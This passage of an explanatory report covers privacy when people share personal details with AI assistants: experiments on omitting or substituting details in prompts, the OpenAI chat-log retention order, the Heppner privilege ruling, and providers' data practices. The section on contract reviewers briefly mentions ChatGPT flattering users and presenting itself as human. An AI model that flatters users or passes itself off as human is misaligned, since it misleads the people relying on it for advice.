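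When someone wants support with an illness, an assistant that doesn't know about the illness can offer only general kindness. But someone asking for help with a spreadsheet loses nothing by not mentioning their asthma. Liu and colleagues interpret the small gains from leaving out such details as a sign that the model was less distracted, but 0.19 points corresponds to a preference of about 55 to 45, which is close to no effect.

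The largest loss comes from deleting social details when the user wants a task done. An assistant can't draft a tactful message to a sister-in-law if it doesn't know who the message is for. Social details matter surprisingly little in personal support, where people often want to talk about their relationships. Casual chat and role-play may have pulled that average towards zero, so the result doesn't show that someone seeking help with a divorce can leave the divorce out.

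### A gap or a false fact

Instead of deleting a detail, a user can replace it with an invented one. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment this way, telling Gemini to choose realistic, common substitutes. They compared the two methods by subtracting one effect from the other:

D = ΔR(remove) − ΔR(replace)

If D is positive, deleting the detail does less damage, and if D is negative, inventing a substitute does less. For health details, D was −1.64 in personal support and +14.04 in task execution. Rearranging the formula gives the effect of the substitute itself, which is ΔR(remove) − D:

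- In personal support, −5.78 − (−1.64) = −4.14.
- In task execution, 0.19 − 14.04 = −13.85.

In a supportive conversation, a made-up health detail lowers the answer's score by about 4 points, somewhat less than leaving the detail out does. In a practical task, a made-up detail lowers the score by about 14 points, while leaving it out doesn't lower the score.

A false fact can do more harm than a missing one because the assistant can't tell that anything is missing. Suppose someone with depression asks for a letter requesting time off work. Without the diagnosis, the assistant can write "for medical reasons" or ask what to put, and the letter will probably be good enough. If the prompt contains "back injury" instead, the assistant may write about lifting and physiotherapy, and the user has to find and correct every sentence based on the false injury.

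In a supportive conversation, the assistant can still infer from a substitute detail that something is wrong and respond with sympathy, but its advice may be bad. If "drinking" became "smoking", the reply might be just as kind but fail to mention that a heavy drinker who stops suddenly may need medical help. The woman in Kwesi and colleagues' interviews who attributed her problems to a 65-year-old character similarly risked getting advice suited to the wrong age.

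### Deleting two details at once

Details can also depend on each other. To measure this, Liu and colleagues deleted pairs of statements and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones:

I = ΔR(A,B) − (ΔR(A) + ΔR(B))

Two invented cases show what the sign of I means. In the first, a user says they drink every evening and take sleeping pills. The assistant needs both facts to warn against combining them. Deleting either fact removes the warning and lowers the score by 6 points. Deleting both also lowers it by 6, because there is only one warning to lose, so I is −6 − (−6 − 6) = +6. In the second, a user asking about meals says they have diabetes and inject insulin before eating. The assistant can get most of what it needs from either fact, so deleting one lowers the score by only 1 point. Deleting both lowers it by 8, so I is −8 − (−1 − 1) = −6.

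A positive score therefore fits facts that are useful only together, and a negative score fits facts that can stand in for each other. Liu and colleagues label them the other way round, calling negative scores synergy and positive scores antagonism, by which they mean that the two details are redundant. Their example of redundancy is a user who mentions both being a student and studying. But if either statement is enough, deleting one should worsen the answer only a little and deleting both should worsen it much more, which gives a negative score.

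| Pair of details | Purpose of the prompt | I | Liu and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health; interests and beliefs | All | −6.05 | Synergy |
| Behaviour; social | All | +4.14 | Antagonism |
| Health; work and education | Personal interaction and support | +28.2 | Antagonism |
| Social; interests and beliefs | Task execution | +47.8 | Antagonism |

The first result suggests that a user who leaves out a health condition gets a more useful answer if they still mention the interests connected with it. However, anyone who reads the message may then be able to guess the condition from those interests.

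The two largest scores are hard to believe as general results. In personal support, deleting health details alone lowered scores by an average of 5.78 points. If that average holds for the pairs in the third row, either deleting the job alone lowered scores by more than 22 points or deleting both details improved the answers. It seems more likely that a few odd prompts produced the large scores. The result therefore only weakly supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that an assistant offering support gains nothing from knowing someone's job once it knows about their health.

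### How far to trust the scores

The averages come without margins of error, and some probably rest on very few cases. The 384 prompts contain 1,920 statements, spread over 42 combinations of purpose and kind of statement. In the full collection, 3.1% of statements concern health and 9.1% of prompts seek personal interaction. If the 384 prompts had the same mix, and health came up equally often for every purpose, the figure of −5.78 would rest on only about five statements. Health probably comes up more often when people seek personal interaction, so the real number is likely higher, but the same mix would give only about 60 health statements across all six purposes.

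Two features of the design probably make details look less valuable than they are. Gemini was told to "remove or generalize" the statement, so it may have replaced a diagnosis with "a health condition" instead of deleting it. The synthetic prompts were also complete questions before a model added the personal details, so removing those details should do little harm. Gemini may also have damaged some prompts while editing them, which would have the opposite effect. A control in which it reworded the prompt without deleting anything would have shown how much of the loss came from the editing.

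Liu and colleagues also do not specify whether the reward model scored the second answer against the original prompt or the edited one. This matters most for substitutes, because the model could detect that an answer dealt with the wrong illness only if it was given the original prompt. If it was given the edited one, the loss of 13.85 points would need another explanation.

Even perfect scores would measure predicted preference, not whether an answer helps someone drink less. It is also unclear whether models can judge personal answers well. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested models as judges, including on errors in which an answer made too little use of what was known about the user. People recognised 94.4% of these errors, while the best model recognised 63.9%. If reward models also tend to miss them, ΔR understates how much a missing detail worsens an answer.

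Other comparisons between model judges and people give mixed results. In a small pilot for *Fund2Persona* (2026), 15 people with experience of finance or investing chose between pairs of personalised financial advice, and model judges made the same choice 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four model judges against the opinions of people who had received personalised research reports written for them by a system. The judges predicted these people's satisfaction no better than always guessing the most common answer. Models may be able to imitate an outsider's opinion of personal advice without knowing what the person who asked for it wanted, and in counselling that person's view matters most.

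### Other measurements of what context adds

Two studies of high-stakes advice agree that personal context makes answers better. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether it makes them safer. They wrote 14,000 scenarios about subjects such as health, relationships and money, and gave six models each question with and without a profile of the user. In one scenario, the user asked whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still loved, and the profile described the user as 23 and anxious. With profiles, the average safety score rose from 2.79 to 4.00 out of 5. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because one of the three things the score measures is how well the answer fits the user's circumstances. The other two, sensitivity to risk and empathy, matter in any counselling conversation.

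An assistant can achieve most of this gain without the whole profile. Wu and colleagues also built a system that chooses which facts to ask for and waits to give advice until it has enough information. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised the score from 2.86 to 3.77, about three-quarters of the gain from a full profile. A user could therefore share little at first and let the assistant ask for more, though they might lose track of how much they have told it.

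In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested which users gain most from including personal details in their questions. They put questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model rate the safety of each answer twice, once without knowing who had asked and once with a profile of the user. For the most vulnerable users, such as people with a chronic illness, debts and nobody to help them, the rating fell from 5 out of 7 to 3 when the judge saw the profile. When the researchers added one, three or five personal facts to the questions, the rating with the profile rose to nearly 4 for these users but hardly changed for people with few vulnerabilities. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check the judge against human experts.

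They also asked professionals which facts matter most for safe advice, and asked ordinary users which facts they would most likely mention. For health questions, the professionals' top five and the users' top five had 4.5 facts in common on average. People seem to have a fairly good sense of what is relevant, at least when someone shows them a list.

A fourth experiment appears to show the opposite. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, searched for the least a user could disclose and still get an adequate answer. Their program started with the most heavily edited version of each prompt and restored details until GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the reply as covering every key point. With GPT-5 answering open-ended prompts, the program could delete 85.7% of the personal details and make another 8.6% vaguer, while the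 remaining 5.7% had to stay unchanged. For 176 of these prompts, all from the ShareGPT collection of real chats, the results by type of detail were as follows.

| Detail | Deleted | Made vaguer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer or other organisation | 95.9% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Name | 93.6% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Age | 91.1% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Marital status (11 cases) | 90.9% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Occupation | 88.3% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
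| Health (49 cases) | 87.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Date or time | 77.7% | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| Place | 68.8% | 18.0% | 13.1% |

The prompts were of every sort, and health was probably incidental in most of them, as it was in Liu and colleagues' practical tasks, so the result doesn't show that seven in eight health details are useless to a counsellor. The test was also easier to pass. Zhou and colleagues replaced each deleted detail with a label for its type, so GPT-5 could still tell that the user had mentioned a health matter, and they put the real detail back into the reply before GPT-4o judged it. A reply also passed if it covered the key points, even if it was colder or less useful than the original. The figures for names and employers are more convincing, because there is seldom a reason for advice to depend on them.

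### What people notice

The best evidence from people comes from a Google DeepMind trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 992 people discussed relationships with an AI adviser for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three advisers. One had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire about their life, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third started each day with no information about them.

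People rated the two personalised advisers as considerably more personal, but not as more competent, and did not find their replies more appropriate. Ratings of usefulness rose at the same pace for all three advisers. At the end of the first day, people were less inclined to follow the advice of either personalised adviser. The memory of one was still empty, so the instruction to personalise may have put people off more than the personal information did.

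This result is compatible with the finding that health details matter in personal support, because participants could tell the adviser whatever they liked during the conversation. Even the adviser without the background file heard about the problem. The trial found little value in adding a file of extra facts, but it did not test what happens when someone withholds the main problem, such as a person who wants help with their drinking but doesn't mention it. The researchers also set the topics and did not measure whether participants' relationships improved.

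Akbulut and colleagues found some signs that memory encourages disclosure. Over the five days, the number of personal details participants shared rose faster with the adviser that had a memory, although participants did not report opening up more. If that holds outside the trial, memory may expose more personal information without making the help noticeably better.

### What a counselling message can leave out

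The message "I have been drinking since my divorce and my manager has noticed" already omits the names of the people and the employer, which are the details that can be left out with the least effect on the answer. The user can probably also leave out background from earlier conversations that has no bearing on the problem. They can usually replace a town with a country or state, which is enough for advice about employment law, and an exact date with "about six months ago". They can often be vague about age and occupation too, but someone who drives for a living should say so, because it changes what is safe.

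The message needs to include how much and how often the person drinks, any medication, any thoughts of self-harm, the divorce, and the fact that the manager has noticed. If a detail feels too private to give exactly, a vague version is safer than a false one, and leaving it out lets the assistant ask about it.

Withholding details that barely affect the advice protects less privacy than it seems to, because those details mostly identify the user, and the user's account already does that. The details that make the advice useful are the ones the user would least want an employer or a court to read.

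## Chat logs in court: the OpenAI retention order and United States v. Heppner

An American court can order almost anyone to hand over records that bear on a case, including conversations with an AI assistant. In a civil lawsuit this happens during discovery, the stage before trial when each side obtains relevant material from the other. If they disagree, a judge considers whether the material is relevant and whether it is proportional, meaning worth the cost and intrusion of getting it. The main exception is privilege, a legal rule that keeps certain conversations, such as those with a lawyer or therapist, out of evidence. Two cases in the same federal court in New York have tested how these rules apply to chatbots. Newspapers in the OpenAI case won access to millions of ChatGPT conversations by people who were not part of the lawsuit, and prosecutors in United States v. Heppner won the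 right to read the defendant's exchanges with Claude.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and that ChatGPT reproduced some of them in its answers. Other publishers and authors have similar claims in the same litigation. To prove that ChatGPT reproduced their work, the plaintiffs wanted to see its conversations with users, but OpenAI was deleting some of them, including ones that users had asked it to delete.

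On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete and to store them separately. The order covered temporary chats and chats that users deleted. OpenAI replied that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. In *Order* (Wang, 2025), issued three days later, the judge refused to reconsider because the deleted chats might differ from the rest. At a hearing in January, she had imagined someone who used ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to erase everything. If many people did that, a sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying.

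District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. He also suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. The inference has little bearing on most users. Someone who deletes a chat about their drinking, for example, has an obvious reason unrelated to copyright. But the court needed only a possibility that the deleted chats differed from the saved ones, and to protect that evidence it overrode the choice of everyone who had deleted a chat.

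The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but some customers were exempt. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists those with Enterprise and Edu accounts, and businesses with zero data retention. Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not store prompts and answers after replying, so there was nothing to preserve. A student using a university's Edu account was therefore better protected from the order than someone who paid for Pro.

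OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang filed an order confirming the change on 9 October. According to *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025), the logs already saved remained available for the case, and OpenAI had to keep preserving data from accounts that the Times had flagged. OpenAI said it was free to delete conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, but would still hold some other users' data from April to September 2025, accessible only to a small legal and security team. The period probably starts in April because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so some chats deleted that month were still on its systems when the retention order arrived.

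### Twenty million conversations

The court never ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs all these deleted chats. It did order OpenAI to hand over a sample of earlier conversations, from December 2022 to November 2024. According to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025), that sample excluded deleted, temporary and Enterprise chats.

The plaintiffs first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then said it had intended to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but the plaintiffs wanted all 20 million. Wang sided with the plaintiffs in November 2025 and again in December, and Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026.

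Wang found every conversation in the sample relevant. Those that reproduce news articles support the newspapers' claim. The others are relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI argues that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the plaintiffs' work, so even a conversation about a divorce is relevant as an example of how people use the product.

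On proportionality, Wang accepted that the concern for users' privacy was sincere but thought the burden on them was small. The sample was a tiny part of OpenAI's logs, the company was removing identifiers from it, and a protective order restricted the use of what the plaintiffs received. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein agreed Wang had balanced the interests adequately.

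In a memorandum filed that December, OpenAI (2025) argued that de-identification could not give users the privacy protection the court expected. The process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it is not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical or financial details. The company also noted that in 2006, after AOL published the searches of 650,000 anonymised users, two Times reporters identified one of them.

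OpenAI proposed a narrower search, in which the parties would look for keywords and n-grams (runs of consecutive words that a conversation shares with an article) and OpenAI would hand over the matches. The plaintiffs and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would be relevant in this way, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. For everything else, the parties could use classifiers, programs that label conversations by type, so that nobody on the plaintiffs' side would have to read the conversations. The plaintiffs had objected that such searches could reveal their lawyers' strategy, but OpenAI answered that both sides had already used these methods elsewhere in the case.

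OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision in which a federal appeals court stopped the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations because nobody had first limited it to the relevant ones. According to National Law Review, Stein thought that case was different because the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and no one disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them. He also found no rule requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method.

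OpenAI had its own reasons for wanting the plaintiffs to see less, but it was right that a conversation without names can still reveal who wrote it. The lawyers and experts who read the sample have little reason to look for that person, though, so the protective order probably does more for the user's privacy than de-identification does.

In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI also complained that no court would let people suing Google search the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), by three lawyers at Milbank, explains that a federal statute, the Stored Communications Act, limits what people in a civil case can demand from an email or cloud storage provider, but probably doesn't cover consumer chatbots. The lawyers think the order would probably have been unlawful if the statute had covered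 chats. An email about a divorce is therefore harder to obtain from the provider than the same words typed into ChatGPT, although the writer might consider both equally private.

Belanger (2026), in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, reports that the plaintiffs soon demanded sanctions against OpenAI and the recovery of what could be millions of deleted chats. On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, but put off deciding on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, add that these logs were anonymous and recently discovered, and that the parties had yet to discuss how to protect users'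 privacy. The two production orders cover 108 million conversations. As of August 2026, OpenAI's public notice about the deleted chats from 2025 showed no update since October 2025 and gave no date for erasing them.

| Logs | Period | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted and temporary ChatGPT conversations | April to September 2025 | OpenAI had to keep them |
| Sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations | December 2022 to November 2024 | OpenAI must give them to the plaintiffs without identifiers |
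| A further 88 million ChatGPT conversations | Before OpenAI installed the filter | OpenAI must give them to the plaintiffs |
| The Times's own AI logs | From late 2023 | The Times may withhold them |

### Why the Times could withhold its own logs

OpenAI and Microsoft had also sought logs from the Times, whose employees use OpenAI's models through an internal tool called ChatExplorer. The companies asked for every prompt and answer, arguing that these would show the models helping journalism. Wang refused in September 2025 and gave her reasons in *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs* (Wang, 2025).

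Fair use depends on what the copier does with a work, so the Times's use of OpenAI's models was irrelevant to whether OpenAI's use of the newspaper's articles was fair. The Times can't infringe its own copyright, so its logs could not help show how often other people infringed it. Nobody disputed that its staff used the models for ordinary tasks, and reading each conversation would only have confirmed this. Reviewing and producing the logs would also have cost nearly $1 million and taken three months, according to Mealey's *Magistrate Judge Won't Order Production Of NYT's AI Chat Usage* (2025).

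OpenAI objected that the court had protected the private material of a company that had chosen to sue, while exposing that of users who had no part in the case. The two decisions can be reconciled, because Wang's refusal rested on relevance and burden, and the public's conversations can show whether ChatGPT gives people the Times's articles. But the court could have treated most of the 20 million conversations as it treated the Times's logs. If the parties could establish that journalists use a chatbot for ordinary work without reading what the journalists typed, classifiers could probably have established the same about everyone else. Unlike the Times, which had lawyers to make its objections, ChatGPT's users depended on OpenAI to object for them.

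### Heppner's exchanges with Claude

The ChatGPT users in the copyright case were not parties to it, but prosecutors wanted to read Bradley Heppner's conversations because he was the defendant. Heppner, a financial executive, was under investigation for fraud and already had lawyers when he used Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, but he later shared the reports with them. When FBI agents arrested him in November 2025, they searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

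Judge Jed Rakoff ruled on 10 February 2026 that prosecutors could read Heppner's documents, and a week later he explained why in *Memorandum* (Rakoff, 2026). He believed no court in the country had yet decided the question. Attorney-client privilege protects communications that are between a client and a lawyer, kept confidential, and made for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents lacked "at least two, if not all three" of these elements.

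Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff considered that enough to defeat the privilege claim. Some commentators had compared using an assistant to writing in an online word processor, where it makes no difference whether the software is a lawyer. Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't create privilege either. He wrote that recognised privileges require a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined for breaking them.

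Rakoff also held that the exchanges were not confidential, relying heavily on Anthropic's privacy policy. Under the policy, Anthropic collected what users typed and what Claude answered, used this data for training, and could disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. It could disclose personal data in connection with a dispute even without a subpoena. Rakoff also cited Stein's order of January 2026, which held that people have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily share with a chatbot's provider and that the provider keeps in the normal course of business. Stein's order concerned a sample of conversations with names removed, while Rakoff was ruling on the files of a named defendant who faced prison.

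Rakoff thought the purpose of the exchanges was "a closer call". Heppner said he had used Claude to talk to his lawyers. If they had told him to do so, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent, much as an accountant who helps a lawyer can. Because Heppner had acted on his own, the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude disclaims giving any. When prosecutors asked about this, it replied that it was not a lawyer. The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers had told him in confidence, he had given up the privilege over that too.

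Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit or a prosecution. Rakoff rejected this argument because the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and the documents neither came from Heppner's lawyers nor reflected their strategy. The case ended in May 2026 with convictions for securities fraud, wire fraud and other charges.

### Should a privacy policy decide?

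Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, think Rakoff reached the right result but should have stopped once he found that Claude was not a lawyer. They argue that his reasoning about confidentiality conflicts with how courts treat other software. A law firm that keeps privileged documents in the cloud does not lose the privilege if the vendor takes reasonable steps to protect them. In 2024 the federal appeals court above Rakoff's held that a defendant could still reasonably expect his emails to be private from the government, even though Google's terms of service warned users that it might review their content. Curl and Kshirsagar consider the terms of Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 similar to Anthropic's, so Rakoff's approach could threaten the privilege for almost anything a client writes online.

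The Milbank lawyers see a larger difference between chatbots and email. They note that OpenAI reserves the right to disclose consumer chats "in [its] sole discretion", and that Anthropic may do so in any manner the law permits. But they also describe a hurried decision, in which prosecutors quoted Anthropic's consumer policy without documents showing which terms governed Heppner's account, and Rakoff ruled before the defence could file a written reply.

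Rakoff also did not discuss whether a user could opt out of training, or whether Heppner had. If training on a conversation counts against its confidentiality, someone who has opted out should have a stronger claim. Opting out might not be enough, though, because the Milbank lawyers note that the company keeps its right to disclose a chat. Curl and Kshirsagar would have courts consider whether the person prepared the material for a lawyer, whether it reveals privileged advice, and whether the person took reasonable steps to keep it private.

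The government did not need Anthropic's help to get these documents, because agents found them in Heppner's home with a search warrant that his lawyers did not challenge. Agents could have seized the files of a model running entirely on his own computer in the same way. Running one might still have helped him argue for privilege, since no company would have received his words. Rakoff contrasted the exchanges with confidential notes a client writes for a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with an outsider. It is less clear whether such notes are privileged. The defence compared the exchanges to an agenda on a legal pad, which the Milbank lawyers say courts have long protected. Curl and Kshirsagar think the same material on a legal pad would probably have had no protection if it had been seized before Heppner gave it to his lawyer.

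### Warner v. Gilbarco

On the day Rakoff announced his ruling, a federal court in Michigan reached a different result (International Bar Association, *In initial rulings, US federal courts split*). Sohyon Warner was suing without a lawyer over employment discrimination and had used ChatGPT to help prepare her court papers. According to NAAG (2026), the association of American state attorneys general, the defendants asked the court to make her hand over all her AI logs. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused, holding that the work product doctrine protected both her questions and ChatGPT's answers (Cleary Gottlieb, *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI*).

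The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, so her exchanges with ChatGPT were the legal preparation that the work product doctrine is meant to protect. The federal rule for civil cases also expressly covers material that a party prepares, while Rakoff was following criminal and grand jury decisions that focus on lawyers. People generally lose work product protection only by showing the material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will see it. OpenAI's access to Warner's chats therefore mattered much less than Anthropic's access did to Heppner's claim of attorney-client privilege.

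*Warner* doesn't protect someone who talks to an assistant about their drinking, because they are looking for support, not preparing a lawsuit. If their former spouse later sues for custody, the doctrine won't protect what they typed before anyone thought of going to court.

### How conversations become evidence

Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) searched public records and local news for their Washington Post article *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* and found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. The true number is certainly higher, because police and parties to civil cases do not have to present everything they obtain, and many lawsuits settle before either side presents evidence.

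In many of these cases the conversations came from the user's own device, often after the user had agreed to a search, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. A Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 cars let police look through his phone. On the night of the damage he had asked ChatGPT whether there was any way they could know it was him. He pleaded guilty and received five years' probation. He could have made the police get a warrant, but a lawyer who specialises in such searches told the Post that most people consent.

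Authorities also request user data from AI providers. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to government agencies in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. That is still very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal reverse warrant, in which investigators had some prompts and OpenAI had to identify who wrote them. Companies sometimes report users to the police without being asked, as OpenAI did with a Florida man who had described plans to murder his former girlfriend.

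In civil cases, one side can demand chats directly from the other. In Michigan, a tyre salesman was sued by his former employer, and his lawyer volunteered a complete search of his devices. The search found a conversation in which he asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. The judge treated his conduct as compelling evidence that he had deliberately withheld information, and awarded the employer legal fees. Once a lawsuit has begun, deleting a conversation can hurt someone's case more than its contents would.

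The Post's example closest to counselling is that of a teenager, known in court papers as R.K.C., who sued four social media companies over addiction and mental health problems. He asked ChatGPT to explain something his father had said about a possible settlement. The companies' lawyers put this and other intimate conversations into the public record. His own lawyer said that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he wouldn't tell a therapist, a parent or a friend, without realising that they could end up in an opposing expert's report.

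### What a therapist's privilege protects

R.K.C. might have had more protection if he had asked a therapist. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the family of a man shot dead by a police officer sought the notes from the officer's later counselling sessions with a licensed social worker. The Supreme Court refused, holding that federal courts must protect confidential communications between a licensed psychotherapist and a patient during diagnosis or treatment. It also held that judges may not set this protection aside merely because the evidence would be useful. Every state has a version of this privilege, though the details vary.

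The privilege covers what patients and therapists say to each other but not the underlying facts, so a lawyer in a custody dispute may still ask a parent under oath how much they drink. Patients can waive it, and many courts hold that they do so by suing over harm to their mental health. R.K.C.'s case was such a suit, so the companies might have obtained notes from a real therapist too. The Supreme Court also suggested that the privilege must sometimes give way when only the therapist's disclosure can prevent serious harm.

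The privilege does not cover conversations with a chatbot, because the chatbot has no licence and the company that runs it is not treating anyone. Laura Abelson, a law professor, told the Post it was very unlikely that any court would find such conversations privileged unless lawmakers acted. A third of the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed thought a health privacy law covered their chats. They were wrong, and such a law would not have made the chats privileged anyway.

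A further risk of using an assistant alongside a therapist is that it could weaken the privilege that protects the therapy sessions themselves. If Heppner gave up the privilege over his lawyers' advice by typing it into Claude, a court might reason the same way about a patient who pastes notes from a session into ChatGPT and asks what they mean.

### Should there be an AI privilege?

In June 2025, a few weeks after the retention order, Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege" and wrote that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". People now take the same problems to AI as to these professionals, and some have no professional to go to. Curl and Kshirsagar similarly argue that a client who can pay an interpreter or an accountant to help them deal with a lawyer keeps attorney-client privilege, while one who uses a cheap AI tool for the same work may lose it. Uninsured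 people who rely on AI for their mental health are in much the same position.

The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Jaffee* supports Altman only in part. The majority thought that patients would not speak frankly without a privilege, so much of the evidence would never exist and courts would gain little by refusing one. People already speak frankly to chatbots without a privilege, but some do so because they wrongly believe the law protects them, and they may say less as more chat logs appear in court. In his dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia objected that people had always taken their troubles to parents, friends and bartenders without a privilege. His objection also applies to chatbots, which have at least as much in common with bartenders as with psychiatrists.

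Legal scholars have raised the objection, which Rakoff adopted, that a privilege belongs to a relationship with someone who has professional duties. A therapist who betrays a patient can lose their licence, while a chatbot company makes its promises in a privacy policy that it can rewrite. The scope of a privilege would also be hard to set. A therapy session has a beginning, an end and a purpose, but one ChatGPT account may hold a conversation about grief, a spreadsheet and a question about whether the police can trace a crime. A privilege for all of it would have kept the Missouri student's messages out of evidence, while a privilege for counselling alone would require a judge to decide which messages were counselling. A broad privilege would also have given OpenAI a much stronger reason to withhold the 20 million conversations from the newspapers.

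Smaller changes could meet some of these objections. Congress could give chats the protection that the Stored Communications Act gives email, which would make it harder for someone in a civil case to get them from the provider, though not from the user's phone. Courts could treat a chatbot that a therapist prescribes and supervises as the therapist's agent, as Rakoff suggested they might do for lawyers, but this wouldn't help people who use an assistant because they can't get a therapist.

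Even a full privilege would control only what a court may hear, not what the provider does with the conversation.

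## What providers do with conversations, and the settings users are given

Few conversations with an assistant reach a court, but the company that runs the assistant may use any of them to train models, choose advertisements or supply facts for later chats. It may also pay people to read them. The makers of four of the best-known assistants set quite different terms for personal accounts, and companies change such terms often. The table combines the terms announced by early 2026 with reports about human review from September 2026.

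| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | On unless the user opts out | The user chooses, but Anthropic's 2025 notice had the switch already on | On for adults unless they turn off "Keep Activity" | On, with no general opt-out in the US |
| Retention with training on | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to five years in training data | 18 months unless the user changes it | No fixed period |
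| Retention with training off | The same | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 72 hours | Does not apply |
| Human review | Staff and contractors, some of whom rate replies | Chats of users who allow training, and suspected misuse | Some saved chats, which Google may keep for three years | Meta's terms allow it |
| Advertising | On cheaper US plans since February 2026 | None | Google said in January 2026 that it had no plans for ads in the app | Meta has used chats to choose ads since December 2025, though not in every region |
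| Memory across chats | On by default | Optional | On by default | Stores facts, which the user can delete |

With some assistants, opting out of training also affects chat storage. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, it can also keep those chats for years. In Gemini, one setting controls both training and storage, so users who turn it off also lose their chat history. In ChatGPT, opting out doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps chats.

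OpenAI has promised not to show advertisements beside conversations about mental health or give advertisers the conversations, and Meta has promised not to use chats about health to choose advertisements. Both promises depend on software recognising what a conversation is about. If someone going through a divorce writes about their drinking, the software would probably recognise the subject as sensitive, but it might not if they ask about cheap one-bedroom flats the next day.

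### The people who read chats

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes from beginning to end, and rate the replies. According to internal documents, the contractors were teaching ChatGPT to flatter people less and to stop presenting itself as human. Users stand to benefit, because an assistant that agrees with everything makes a poor counsellor. But someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

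The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. On its page for the filtering software, OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). Reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live. This gives reviewers more details to combine, even if the conversation contains no names. A filter also could not remove the drinking and the divorce, because reviewers need those details to judge the advice.

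Anthropic confirmed that people also read some conversations with Claude, but says they do so only with the user's permission and after it removes information that identifies the account. Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. When reporters asked OpenAI where it told users about such reviews, the company answered only after publication, pointing to a help page.

### Two lawsuits about consent

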